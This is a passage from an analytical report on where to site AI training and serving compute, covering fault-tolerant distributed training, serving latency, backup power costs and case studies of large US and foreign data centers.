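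| Method | What the other sites do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep, no way to drop a site | Stop and reload a checkpoint | $1.09 million |
| Data parallelism that can drop a site | Stall briefly, then continue | About $270,000 |
| Original DiLoCo | Continue until the next exchange, then wait | Up to about $1 million |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Continue without stopping | About $255,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, outage at a generating site | Continue with fewer attempts | About $255,000 or less |

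The original DiLoCo does badly because the sites wait for one another at each exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's latest version, removes that wait. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data. A site that rejoins after a pause receives the current model and resumes training.

When power cuts are only occasional, decoupled training has little advantage over ordinary data parallelism that can drop a site. The advantage is larger when chips fail constantly. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips and found that eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful training. They compare this with 27% for ordinary data parallelism that can't drop failed chips, but a version that can drop them reached 58%.

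Google's simulation also uses a high failure rate, with each chip failing once a year on average, or every 8,760 hours. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours in Meta's recent training runs. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 28 minutes, while the smallest simulated cluster, with 150,000 chips, had a failure every three and a half minutes. Decoupling would therefore help the example cluster less than the simulation suggests.

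In reinforcement learning, an outage is more serious at the site that updates the model than at the sites that generate attempts. The generating sites can continue for a few updates' worth of work, but after that their attempts are too out of date to be useful. An owner should put the chips that update the model at the site with the most reliable power, and can accept more interruptions at the others.

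Planned load reductions are easier to handle. If a heat wave forces one site to cap its power, the operator can give it a smaller share of each batch so the other sites don't have to slow down. Epoch AI notes that a split run could adjust these shares at every step. This is an advantage over a single campus, where a reduction affects the whole run. However, hot weather can cover several sites at once.

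### What companies have done

Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several data-center buildings. Epoch AI thinks the buildings were probably close together and estimates that the run drew 20 to 200 MW. Nvidia tested a similar method by training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio links hundreds of thousands of GPUs in many buildings over a network spanning more than 100 km. Lee and colleagues report that the cluster spent more than 85% of its time on useful work during pretraining and more than 90% during reinforcement learning. Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs working synchronously. Smaller companies are building links over similar distances. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system that connects data centers over 83 km of fiber at 136 terabits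 per second. That is about a fortieth of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's design but more than enough for the example cluster.

Microsoft has built the most ambitious network between distant sites. Its Atlanta data center began operating in October 2025 and has a dedicated fiber connection to a sister site in Wisconsin. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company put the sites so far apart because of where land and power were available. The network has 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier for other purposes.

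Microsoft says the sites can work together on a single training job, but it has not published the speed or size of such a run. The sites may often do different work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes using the network to assign pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to different places. The network is valuable for that even if each pretraining run stays at one site.

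### When a single campus is still the better choice

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about 1 GW and to split runs once they need more than 10 GW. It is less clear about the range in between, though it also predicts that developers will build campuses of several gigawatts before they split runs. Crusoe, for example, has designed a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming that could grow to 10 GW.

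A single campus is simpler to build because every extra site brings its own permits, construction crew and regulators, and a cable across several states needs permits too. The connections between sites also add equipment that can fail, although a ring can lose one link and still connect every site. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method designed for separate sites as well as methods that need too much communication for separate sites.

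The case for splitting depends on how hard it is to get a large grid connection. According to Epoch AI, requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months, and utilities are wary of spending heavily on lines for a single customer that might go bankrupt. The highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

However, all 23 sites in Epoch AI's design are above 300 MW, so they could face the same long wait as a larger campus. To get power sooner, an owner would have to choose smaller sites, find places where the grid already has spare capacity, or accept a flexible connection at each site. The 100 MW example cluster is already below the 200 MW threshold, so splitting it makes sense only if a suitable single site would take months longer.

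## Where serving can be sited, and when it should share a site with training

A serving fleet is easier to split across sites than a training run, because each copy of the model answers its own requests without waiting for the others. Many people believe the copies also have to be near users, which would rule out many places with cheap or quickly available power. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025) argues this with examples such as self-driving cars and connected ambulances. Equinix rents out data-center space in large cities, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

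### How much delay distance adds

Light in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer, and both the request and the reply have to make the trip. For a site $d$ kilometers away, the shortest possible delay is

$$t = 2 \times d \times 5\ \text{microseconds}$$

At 4,000 km, roughly the distance from New York to San Francisco, this is 40 milliseconds (ms).

Real delays are longer because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds time. Cerebrium's *Where Latency Goes in an AI Inference Pipeline* reports 150 to 250 ms between London and servers in the eastern United States, where the minimum is about 60 ms. With servers in Britain, the delay was still 30 to 70 ms. Cerebrium sells hosting for AI models and was advertising its British servers, but even if the 40 ms grew in the same proportion as its transatlantic figures, it would only reach 100 to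 170 ms.

Current models take much longer than that to start answering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures the time until the first piece of the answer arrives, including any time the model spends reasoning. The table uses its pages *GPT-6 Astra*, *Claude Fable 5.1* and *LLM Leaderboard*. Newer versions have replaced the first two models.

| Model and setting | Time until the answer starts | 40 ms as a share of it |
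|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 200 s | 0.02% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 5.9 s | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 3.1 s | 1.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 2.3 s | 1.8% |
| Celeris-1 | 0.69 s | 6% |
| Tiny Aya Global | 0.20 s | 20% |

The ten highest-ranked models with a recorded time on the leaderboard took between 36 seconds and nearly five and a half minutes. These times include some network delay, because Artificial Analysis runs the tests from a single Google cloud region in the central United States, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*.

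Most of the wait comes from reasoning, but long prompts also take time to process. Epoch AI switched reasoning off and found that GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.3 seconds to start replying to a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 15 seconds at 850,000. For Claude Sonnet 5, every 10,000 extra tokens added 0.13 seconds. At that rate, moving the servers 4,000 km away delays the reply about as much as adding 3,000 tokens to the prompt.

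Distance mostly delays the start of a reply, since the rest streams in at the speed the model generates it. Opening a new secure connection usually takes two extra round trips, which brings the minimum delay at 4,000 km to 120 ms. An AI agent that runs tools on the user's computer makes a round trip for each tool call. At 4,000 km, fifty calls would add two seconds to a task, while GPT-6 Astra needs 3 to 19 minutes for a typical task in Artificial Analysis' tests.

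### When a distant site replies sooner

A busy site nearby can respond more slowly than a quiet one on another continent. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) timed short requests to Claude 3 Haiku, a small and now old model, on Amazon's cloud. They sent requests from seven regions to the model in six regions, over three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and collected more than 900,000 measurements.

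The median reply time rose with distance, as expected. But for requests from London, northern Virginia and Oregon, the time within which 95% of replies began was shortest when the request went to another continent. Connection times stayed steady, so Martin and Dogar conclude that requests were probably queuing for chips, though they couldn't see inside Amazon's system to confirm this. Their prompts had fewer than ten tokens, which kept computing time short and should have made distance matter as much as it ever does.

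In *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026) simulated sending each request to a region with cleaner electricity when possible. They used measured network delays between regions and the response-time limits from a standard industry benchmark. The best method cut carbon emissions by up to 60% compared with sending requests to each data center in turn, and about 3% of requests missed their limits.

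A simpler method that more aggressively favored sites with clean power saved about as much carbon, but up to 55% of requests missed their limits because too many had gone to the same few data centers. The savings also shrank as the fleet got busier. An owner considering a remote serving site should therefore look first at how many chips it will have free, then at the distance. *InFactPlanner* (2026), a planning tool for comparing candidate sites, combines records of real requests with each site's weather and electricity supply to estimate response times, power use and emissions.

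Most serving sites are still close to cities. According to Bashir and colleagues, these sites typically draw 10 to 30 MW each, often in rented data centers, and connect to local power lines instead of the high-voltage network. They can use pockets of spare grid capacity too small for a large training campus. Bashir and colleagues think the most likely outcome is a mixture, with urgent requests handled near users and heavier work in regional hubs.

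### Voice, machines and the law

Voice is the main exception among ordinary services. People in conversation typically leave about 200 ms between turns, and the network delay to a distant server could use up most of that. If a voice service allows 50 ms for the network and real delays are three times the minimum, its servers can be up to about 1,700 km away, so two or three well-placed sites could cover the continental United States. If separate models recognize the speech, write the reply and speak it, they should all be at the same site, because each trip between sites adds delay.

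Machines that move have even less time. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.1 meters in 40 ms and nearly 5 meters in 170 ms. It also has to keep driving safely when it loses its connection, and no data center can guarantee that, whether it is in the same city or 4,000 km away. Equinix's example of a car therefore supports putting the computer in the car. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists driving among the uses for computing at or near the source of the data, along with live analysis of city video and work in places with poor connections, such as underground trains and disaster zones.

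Laws can restrict where requests go, however quickly a site can respond. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to send personal data to other countries only if the destination offers adequate protection or the company adopts approved safeguards. China and Russia require companies to store some personal data inside the country. These restrictions depend on borders rather than distance from the user, so a data center in northern Sweden can serve customers in Madrid, more than 3,000 km away, without the data leaving the EU.

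Cloud companies already sell services built around such borders. *HACO* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock lets customers keep their requests within one part of the world or allow them to go to any of Amazon's commercial regions. Customers of some providers' global services never learn which region handled their requests. They evidently accept this for many uses, although a bank or hospital may not.

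### Two ways to keep a service available

A live service needs high availability, but no single site has to provide it. The owner can protect each site against power failures or keep enough capacity elsewhere to take over.

Protecting a site from power failures usually involves three kinds of equipment. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) contains batteries that take over at once and last a few minutes. Diesel generators start within those minutes and run as long as they have fuel. Double feeds bring power to each server along two separate paths, so one failed cable or transformer doesn't shut it down.

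Prices vary a lot between projects, but generators cost roughly $500 to $1,000 per kilowatt installed and a UPS roughly $200 to $500. Together, they cost $70 million to $150 million for a 100 MW site, or $8 million to $16 million a year over 15 years at 7% interest. Double feeds, fuel and maintenance cost extra.

A training cluster on a grid with 99.9% availability can't justify this equipment, because raising availability to 99.99% would recover only $1.9 million of computing a year. For a live service, the equipment would prevent about 8 hours of outages a year, so it would pay for itself if each lost hour costs the owner $1 million to $2 million. That is four to nine times the hourly rental value of the example cluster, but a company whose customers leave after an outage could lose that much.

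The other way is to send the requests to another site. If each of $n$ sites has power for a share $a$ of the time and outages are independent, at least one of them is running for

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

of the time. Two sites with three nines each would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year. That is optimistic, though. One storm can affect neighboring sites, and a software fault can take down all of them at once.

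The surviving sites also need spare capacity to handle the extra requests. Suppose five sites share a peak demand of 100 MW. To cope with losing any one of them, each needs 25 MW instead of 20, so the owner has to buy 25,000 more H100s. Their computing is worth about $526 million a year, more than 30 times the cost of the backup equipment, so it makes no sense to buy them just to stand by for a power cut.

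But a serving fleet has spare chips for most of the day anyway. In the traffic that *ROSE* examines, requests peak at 1.7 times their average, so a fleet sized for the peak has about 41% of its capacity free on average. Five equal sites could lose one and still handle every request whenever demand was below 80% of the peak. At busier times, the operator could take chips back from work that can wait. Rerouting requests to other sites can also reduce a site's load when the grid operator asks.

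Bashir and colleagues describe this as a difference in habits between two industries. Utilities build every part of the grid so that it won't fail, while data-center engineers expect parts to fail and use software to work around them. The data-center approach suits serving well, as long as copies of the model are already loaded at the other sites.

### Microsoft's Atlanta site

Microsoft left out on-site generators, UPS and double power feeds for the GPUs at its Atlanta data center. It says the site can still achieve 99.99% availability for the cost of 99.9% availability.

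Microsoft chose the Atlanta site because its grid supply was already reliable, and omitted the backup equipment for the same reason. The site shows that an owner with a very good grid connection can do without backup, but it isn't evidence that a cluster can train on a supply that often fails.

The decision makes sense for the example cluster. At 99.99% availability, it would lose about $210,000 of computing a year to outages, while a UPS and generators to prevent that would cost at least $8 million a year. Microsoft says leaving them out also lets the site open earlier, which may matter more than the savings on equipment because each month is worth $175 million to the example cluster.

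Microsoft describes what the site can do but gives no record of outages. Its statement also covers only the GPUs, so storage and network equipment may still have conventional backup. The site does have energy storage, but it is meant to smooth the power swings of large training jobs.

Atlanta isn't a training-only site either. Microsoft built it so that the chips can switch between kinds of work, and says the design suits the full range of AI workloads. That would include serving, although the jobs Microsoft names are all parts of training or preparation for it. The location would work well for serving, since every large city in the continental United States is within about 3,500 km, which keeps the minimum round trip to about 35 ms or less.

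### Requests that can wait

Many customers will accept a slower reply if it costs less. *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) announced two grades of service from Google in April 2026, one cheaper and one faster than the standard. The table combines Google's current terms for its Gemini models with those in OpenAI's *Flex processing* and a comparison of batch services by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

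| Service | Price compared with standard | When the reply comes |
|---|---|---|
| Google Priority | 75–100% more | Within seconds |
| Google Flex | 50% less | Target of 1 to 15 minutes |
| Google Batch | 50% less | Within 24 hours |
| OpenAI Flex | Same as OpenAI's batch price | Slower, and sometimes unavailable |
| OpenAI Batch | 50% less | Within 24 hours |

Amazon Bedrock lets a batch job run for up to 168 hours before it times out, but doesn't promise to finish the job within that time. OpenAI suggests its Flex service for testing models and for adding information to large datasets.

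Classmethod's *Try out OpenAI API Flex processing* lists GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written at the standard rate, and at $1 and $6 with either delayed service. Summarizing a million documents, with 2,000 tokens to read and 200 to write for each, would cost $6,400 for immediate results or $3,200 for results by the next day.

A discount of this size comes mainly from using chips that would otherwise be idle, and perhaps partly from charging more to customers who can't wait. Google says Flex runs on off-peak capacity, which it can reclaim for other work. Cheaper electricity can't explain the discount, because at $50/MWh electricity costs about 2% of an H100's rental price, so even free power would justify a discount of only about 2%.

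An operator can run these delayed requests almost anywhere the law allows, including at a training campus. Requests with a 24-hour deadline can wait out a typical load reduction of about two hours, and the operator can send those with a 15-minute target to another site. Google and OpenAI don't say what share of their traffic uses the delayed services, so it is hard to tell how much serving could move this way.

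### How computing divides between training, experiments and serving

The published estimates seem to contradict one another. Serving used about 65% of the electricity consumed by American AI servers in 2024, according to the Berkeley laboratory's figures. Bashir and colleagues (2026) say that serving still accounts for a minority of the energy used in AI computing, though they expect it to overtake training. Topcu and colleagues cite studies in which serving a model over its lifetime emits more than 25 times as much carbon as training it.

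The last figure compares one model's training with all its later use. It is a poor guide to a developer's total computing, because a company also runs many experiments and trains models that it never releases, and these can take more computing than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

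Serving was therefore less than a third of OpenAI's computing spending, but it could still have been the larger share across all AI servers, because many companies that run them never train a frontier model. The OpenAI estimate is also two years old and measures money, while the Berkeley figures measure electricity and rest on assumptions. Nobody has published a full breakdown for a leading developer in 2026.

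The share of compute used for experiments matters most for siting. Experiments are smaller and more numerous than final runs, and each can stop and restart separately, so they can run on whatever chips are free.

### What a shared site gains

If the example cluster did only live serving, with the same daily pattern, an average of 41% of its capacity would be idle. That idle capacity would be worth about $870 million a year at the full rental price. Selling it at the batch discount would still bring in over $400 million a year, nearly ten times the cluster's electricity bill.

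DeepSeek already uses its spare servers for research and training at night. A frontier run would be a poor use of them, because it would have to shrink every morning and would take more than twice as long as on the whole cluster. Interruptions do much less harm to experiments, batch requests, and generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Generating attempts is much like serving, and can take most of the computing used for reinforcement learning.

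Chips can also move from training to serving after a few years, when newer chips take over the largest training runs. For example, xAI built Colossus 1 for training, and Anthropic later announced a deal for its capacity together with higher usage limits for Claude. A site that could only be used for training would be worth less once its chips were no longer used for the largest runs.

If training and serving share a site, the owner could meet a large load reduction by pausing training, without turning away users. For example, if a site devotes 70 MW to training and 30 MW to serving, pausing training frees about 49 MW, because idle machines still draw 30% of their power.

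### What it costs to share

Of the training equipment that serving barely needs, the network is the most expensive. Microsoft's Atlanta site connects each GPU to the others across the building at 800 gigabits per second for training. Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and one Atlanta rack holds up to 72 GPUs with over 14 terabytes of memory in total. Even with the memory needed for users' conversations, several copies could fit in a rack and would hardly use the building-wide network.

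If that network made up a tenth of the cluster's rental value, using the chips only for serving would waste up to $210 million a year, six times what the example cluster saves by moving to a site where power costs 4 cents less per kilowatt-hour. The waste is much smaller if the chips serve during the day and train at night, or if they have already finished their years of training. An owner who expects to serve from the first day should build a cheaper network.

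Backup power is easier to divide. If a fifth of a 100 MW site does live serving, the owner can put a UPS and generators on those 20 MW for about $14 million to $30 million and leave the training chips unprotected. The chips then can't switch freely between serving and training, because only some have backup. Sending requests to other sites during an outage avoids that problem.

Contracts can prevent training and serving from sharing a cluster. A tenant that rents a whole cluster for several years expects to use it day and night, so the landlord can't lend the chips to another customer's service. Sharing is simpler for a company that runs both training and serving, or for a cloud company that sells some capacity on terms that let it take the chips back, as Google does with Flex. Data laws can also limit sharing, because a company may be allowed to train a model at a campus abroad but not to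 process some customer requests there.

At a site with a grid connection like Atlanta's, serving needs little or no extra backup, so the owner gives up little by allowing both training and serving. An off-grid solar site with power for 99% of the year could host live serving only if other sites had room for its requests during the outages. Its batteries are most likely to run out before dawn, though, when local users are asleep and much of the fleet is free. A gas plant without backup, by contrast, can fail in the middle of the working day.

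## Where the large training clusters have been built

If an early start is worth far more than cheap electricity, companies should have put their largest training sites where power came quickly, even when it cost more. This can be checked against Epoch AI's directory of data centers, which in late November 2026 covered 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates each site's power and opening date from satellite images, permits and company statements.

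### Eight of the largest sites

The table lists the five largest sites in the directory, two that should overtake all five when finished, and one in China. The power figures cover only computing equipment, so a whole site draws 20 to 50% more at its peak. Building time runs from the start of land clearing to the first working building.

| Site | Chip owner and users | Power now / planned | Main supply | Building time |
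|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, also used by Anthropic and Cursor | 1,246 / 1,531 MW | On-site gas | 8 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, used by Anthropic | 1,037 / 1,925 MW | Grid | 16 months |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, used by OpenAI | 824 / 824 MW | Grid and on-site gas | 16 months |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 / 1,022 MW | Grid and on-site gas | 41 months |
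| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft, probably also used by OpenAI | 636 / 636 MW | Grid | 30 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft, probably also used by OpenAI | 369 / 2,263 MW | Grid | 33 months |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 / 2,064 MW | Grid, with new gas plants | 48 months (expected) |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei, users unknown | 170 / 351 MW | Unknown | 20 months |

SpaceXAI is the AI company formerly called xAI, now owned by SpaceX. Prometheus's building time is misleadingly long because Meta started the campus as a conventional data center and switched it to AI in early 2025 (GlobeSt, 2026). The power figures are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

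Some of these sites run a lot of inference. New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, a group of Amazon sites in three states. Most of the group's chips were running inference in October 2025, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*. The directory doesn't show how any site divides its time between training and inference.

### Cheapest, soonest or largest?

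The companies don't publish what they pay for electricity at these sites, but state averages for industrial customers are a rough guide. In 2024, they were around $60/MWh in Louisiana, Tennessee and Texas and a little over $80 in Indiana and Wisconsin, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Yet Wisconsin and Indiana have the largest and third-largest planned sites in the table. For the example cluster, a difference of $25/MWh would come to $22 million a year, less than the cost of four days of computing.

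Texas has 15 of the directory's 99 sites, more than any other state. Power there is cheap, and the state connects large users to the grid fairly quickly, so either advantage could explain the number.

The need to build quickly explains the choice of some sites much better than others. SpaceXAI took eight months to start Colossus 2, while Microsoft took two and a half years or more at each of its sites. Three of the seven American sites in Stargate, the data-center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, are using on-site gas to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) concludes that choices like this probably save time but make the sites more expensive.

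Power has been the bottleneck at Prometheus. Meta put chips there in large weatherproof tents because they are quick to build. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), the tents trade redundancy for speed and have no backup diesel generators. By August 2026, twelve tents at the north end of the campus looked complete, but none was running because each group of six needed its own gas plant and neither plant was ready. One of the plants may not be ready until mid-2028.

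Hyperion's location is hard to explain by how soon the site could open. Meta had finished three of the nine main buildings by September 2026, but Epoch AI links the opening to two gas plants that the utility, Entergy, expects to complete by the end of 2028. At the $9 million per megawatt in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, the buildings for Hyperion's first 1.1 GW would cost about $10 billion, so leaving them idle would cost about $700 million a year at 7% interest. Meta can avoid the much larger loss from idle chips by not buying them until the power is ready, and some buildings might start earlier on existing grid capacity.

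Hyperion's main advantage is its room to grow. Meta began with 2,250 acres and has bought another 1,400. Fortune (2026) reports that Entergy will build ten gas plants totaling 7.5 GW for the site, which would expand Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. The state's announcement, Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, describes Hyperion as Meta's largest training cluster and projects that the campus will reach 5 GW of computing equipment.

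Several other owners chose sites with room to expand. Amazon's New Carlisle campus covers 1,200 acres, with 30 buildings planned, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). The local utility expects its peak demand to roughly double, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Switches On $11 Billion Indiana AI Campus for Anthropic*. In Wisconsin, Microsoft took over land once meant for a Foxconn factory and later won approval for 15 more buildings, according to Baxtel.

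Room to grow matters because the largest sites are getting bigger quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would grow eightfold in the 30 months that Microsoft needed in Atlanta.

But a developer doesn't have to expand where it started. OpenAI planned to enlarge its Abilene site to 2.1 GW, then moved the extra capacity to other locations. Microsoft took the neighboring 900 MW site instead.

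### Memphis: starting on gas turbines

xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, was in a disused appliance factory. The company filled it with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a Memphis warehouse of a million square feet in March 2025, as Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports.

Epoch AI's satellite record shows how the site grew:

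- **February 2025:** Land clearing began next to the existing building.
- **September 2025:** The site had batteries and 121 chillers, but xAI had not fully connected its gas turbines.
- **October 2025:** The turbines looked connected, and the first 110,000 GB200 chips were probably running. The site had about 239 MW of computing equipment.
- **April 2026:** Another 110,000 chips brought it to 490 MW.
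- **June 2026:** It reached 946 MW.

xAI put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

The example cluster shows why an owner would rent generators rather than wait for the grid. Newkirk and colleagues assumed a three-year wait for the grid in Texas. If the wait in Memphis had been similar, starting after eight months would have gained 28 months of computing, worth $4.9 billion at full rental value. If the rented generators cost $200/MWh more than the grid, they would add about $410 million to the electricity bill over those 28 months. A landlord that counted only its profit would still gain about $2.7 billion before paying for electricity.

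Gas only partly explains the eight months. Crusoe had to construct new buildings at Abilene, and the first took 16 months even though it could run on an existing 200 MW substation, so xAI probably also saved several months by using an existing warehouse.

SpaceX plans to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, according to The Decoder. xAI had spent $697 million over two years on Tesla Megapack batteries to manage peak loads at its sites, The Next Web reports. Together, these sums equal about four and a half months of rent for the first 110,000 chips at the November 2026 rental price of a B200.

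The legal risk is harder to estimate. The NAACP sued xAI over nearly 30 turbines that it ran without permits near Memphis, and the Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI had broken federal law. SpaceX has warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business. A court order that shut down the example cluster for a month would cost $175 million, as much as rented generators add to costs in a full year. That loss would be serious, but small compared with the value of a two-year lead.

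According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe built 360 MW of gas turbines at Abilene in 13 months, finishing in January 2026. The first building had been running since September, so the turbines mainly helped with the later ones. Cleanview suggests that the turbines could power training until the full grid connection is ready and then become backup, because training can run on less reliable power than inference can. Crusoe, however, says the site draws mainly on the grid.

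### Southern Ohio: starting on existing grid capacity

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 GW of computing equipment at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. It expects the first 800 MW in 2028, "largely using existing AEP infrastructure" (American Electric Power, the local utility). The rest will need new transmission lines and new power plants, including gas plants. Construction will continue through 2032.

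The campus is partly on the site of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium by a process that uses enormous amounts of electricity. That probably helps explain why the site already has so much grid equipment.

At the example cluster's values, 800 MW produces $1.4 billion of computing a month. If electricity in Ohio cost $10/MWh more than at another site, the extra $70 million a year would equal the value of a day and a half of computing. An owner could therefore accept a noticeably higher electricity price to use existing lines, even if doing so brought the start forward by only a week.

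The Ohio site will still start much later than the Memphis site did. The first power should arrive between 16 and 28 months after the announcement. Waiting will hurt OpenAI less than it would hurt an owner with idle chips. The developer SB Energy will build and own the data center, and OpenAI will pay rent only as each part becomes available. The lease runs for 20 years, long enough for OpenAI to install several generations of chips there.

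SB Energy has agreed to pay for all the grid upgrades and new transmission lines that the data center needs. OpenAI says it will use the campus for frontier training and for its products. Its announcement doesn't mention load reductions like those the company accepted in Georgia. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing, so 2028 is a target.

The two projects use the same energy sources in a different order. SpaceXAI started on gas and also draws on the local utility, while OpenAI plans to start on the existing grid and add gas plants later.

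### Does any large site run on intermittent power?

All seven American sites in the table use the grid, gas or both, and none runs on wind or solar power alone. *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, a review of SpaceX's filing to investors, notes that the company paired its large battery installation with gas turbines rather than solar panels.

Some owners buy renewable power, but they rely on the grid when there isn't enough of it. Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant* links Fairwater Wisconsin to a contract for 250 MW of solar generation. In that region, 250 MW of panels might average 50 to 60 MW over a year, and the site already has 369 MW of computing equipment. A Stargate site under construction in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is supposed to get 70% of its power from solar, wind and batteries, but will also have a grid connection.

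Gas is by far the largest planned power source for sites that will supply their own power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity at these sites and estimates that renewables will produce less than 20% of their energy by 2032. Many of these sites may never open.

No owner has reported routinely pausing a frontier run to follow prices or the weather. Epoch AI estimates that sites in its directory typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, and attributes the gap to idle time and maintenance. A site that ran only during California's midday surplus would average less than 30%. A few pauses or load reductions a year wouldn't show up in these averages.

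### Taxes, land and water

Taxes can matter more than electricity prices. At the $29 million per megawatt that Iren is paying, servers for a 100 MW site cost $2.9 billion. A 5% sales tax would add $145 million, as much as the example cluster would save in four years from electricity that is 4 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper. The owner would pay the tax again with each new generation of chips. However, most American states offer exemptions for data-center equipment, so an owner can usually find several candidate sites without this cost.

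Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to analyze company reports, policy documents and news coverage. They conclude that Microsoft and Oracle mainly follow tax incentives and regulation, while Google and Meta look for renewable power and good network connections. Meta's largest planned campus, however, depends on ten new gas plants. The analysis relies on what companies and journalists write about siting, which may differ from the companies' actual reasons for choosing a site.

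Owners seem able to plan for the cost of fiber, as Microsoft did when it linked Atlanta and Wisconsin. Water rarely decides the location either, because owners can choose cooling systems that use little of it. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water instead of evaporating it, and Colossus 2 uses air-cooled equipment. These systems usually need more electricity, but for a training cluster the extra electricity is a cheap way to avoid a dispute over water.

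### Local opposition

Residents can stop a project no matter how valuable it is to its owner. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, although SoftBank had already started work on a Stargate site there. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, a tribe and the Sierra Club are fighting a 500 MW New York project in court, and the state has yet to decide whether the governor's July 2026 order on very large data centers covers it.

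SpaceX faces a similar dispute over Colossus 3, a 6 GW campus it wants to build in Cochise County, Arizona. The state's attorney general asked the county to delay a vote due on December 9, 2026. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX expects the necessary grid upgrades to cost $3.6 billion and might use gas turbines until they are ready. The example cluster's share of such upgrades would be $60 million, or about ten days of computing. A dispute that delayed the cluster's start by a month would cost almost three times as much.

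Developers have reason to spend heavily on local goodwill. In Pike County, OpenAI is adding $40 million for community projects to the $40 million that SB Energy had already promised. The combined $80 million is less than the value of two days of computing from the first 800 MW, using the example cluster's values. OpenAI also announced a compact with communities that host its data centers, days after the November 2026 midterm elections (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*).

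### Export rules and foreign sites

Outside the United States, access to chips can matter more than power. Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, became possible after the Trump administration agreed to allow deliveries of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, according to The Decoder. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, a full year's deliveries would draw about 1.25 GW. The cluster is part of a planned 5 GW campus, which would therefore take at least four years to fill, even if it received every chip.

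In late October 2026, the campus's first 200 MW was still due to start by the end of the year, as EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

American and Chinese rules have together kept Nvidia's H200 out of China. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States requires Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad. Nvidia had orders but had not shipped any H200s to China.

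Horinger therefore uses Huawei's Ascend chips. It has about a seventh of Colossus 2's power but only an eighteenth of its computing capacity, so it needs about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. Cheap power could offset the cost of the extra electricity, but not a shortage of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and could let it build some of the world's largest AI data centers.

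### Data centers in orbit

SpaceX also wants to put AI data centers in space, where solar panels can get sunlight almost all the time. The Next Web reports that a panel in orbit receives about five times as much energy as one on the ground. In constant sunlight, the example cluster would need about 75 MW of panels, compared with 890 MW in southern California, and far fewer batteries.

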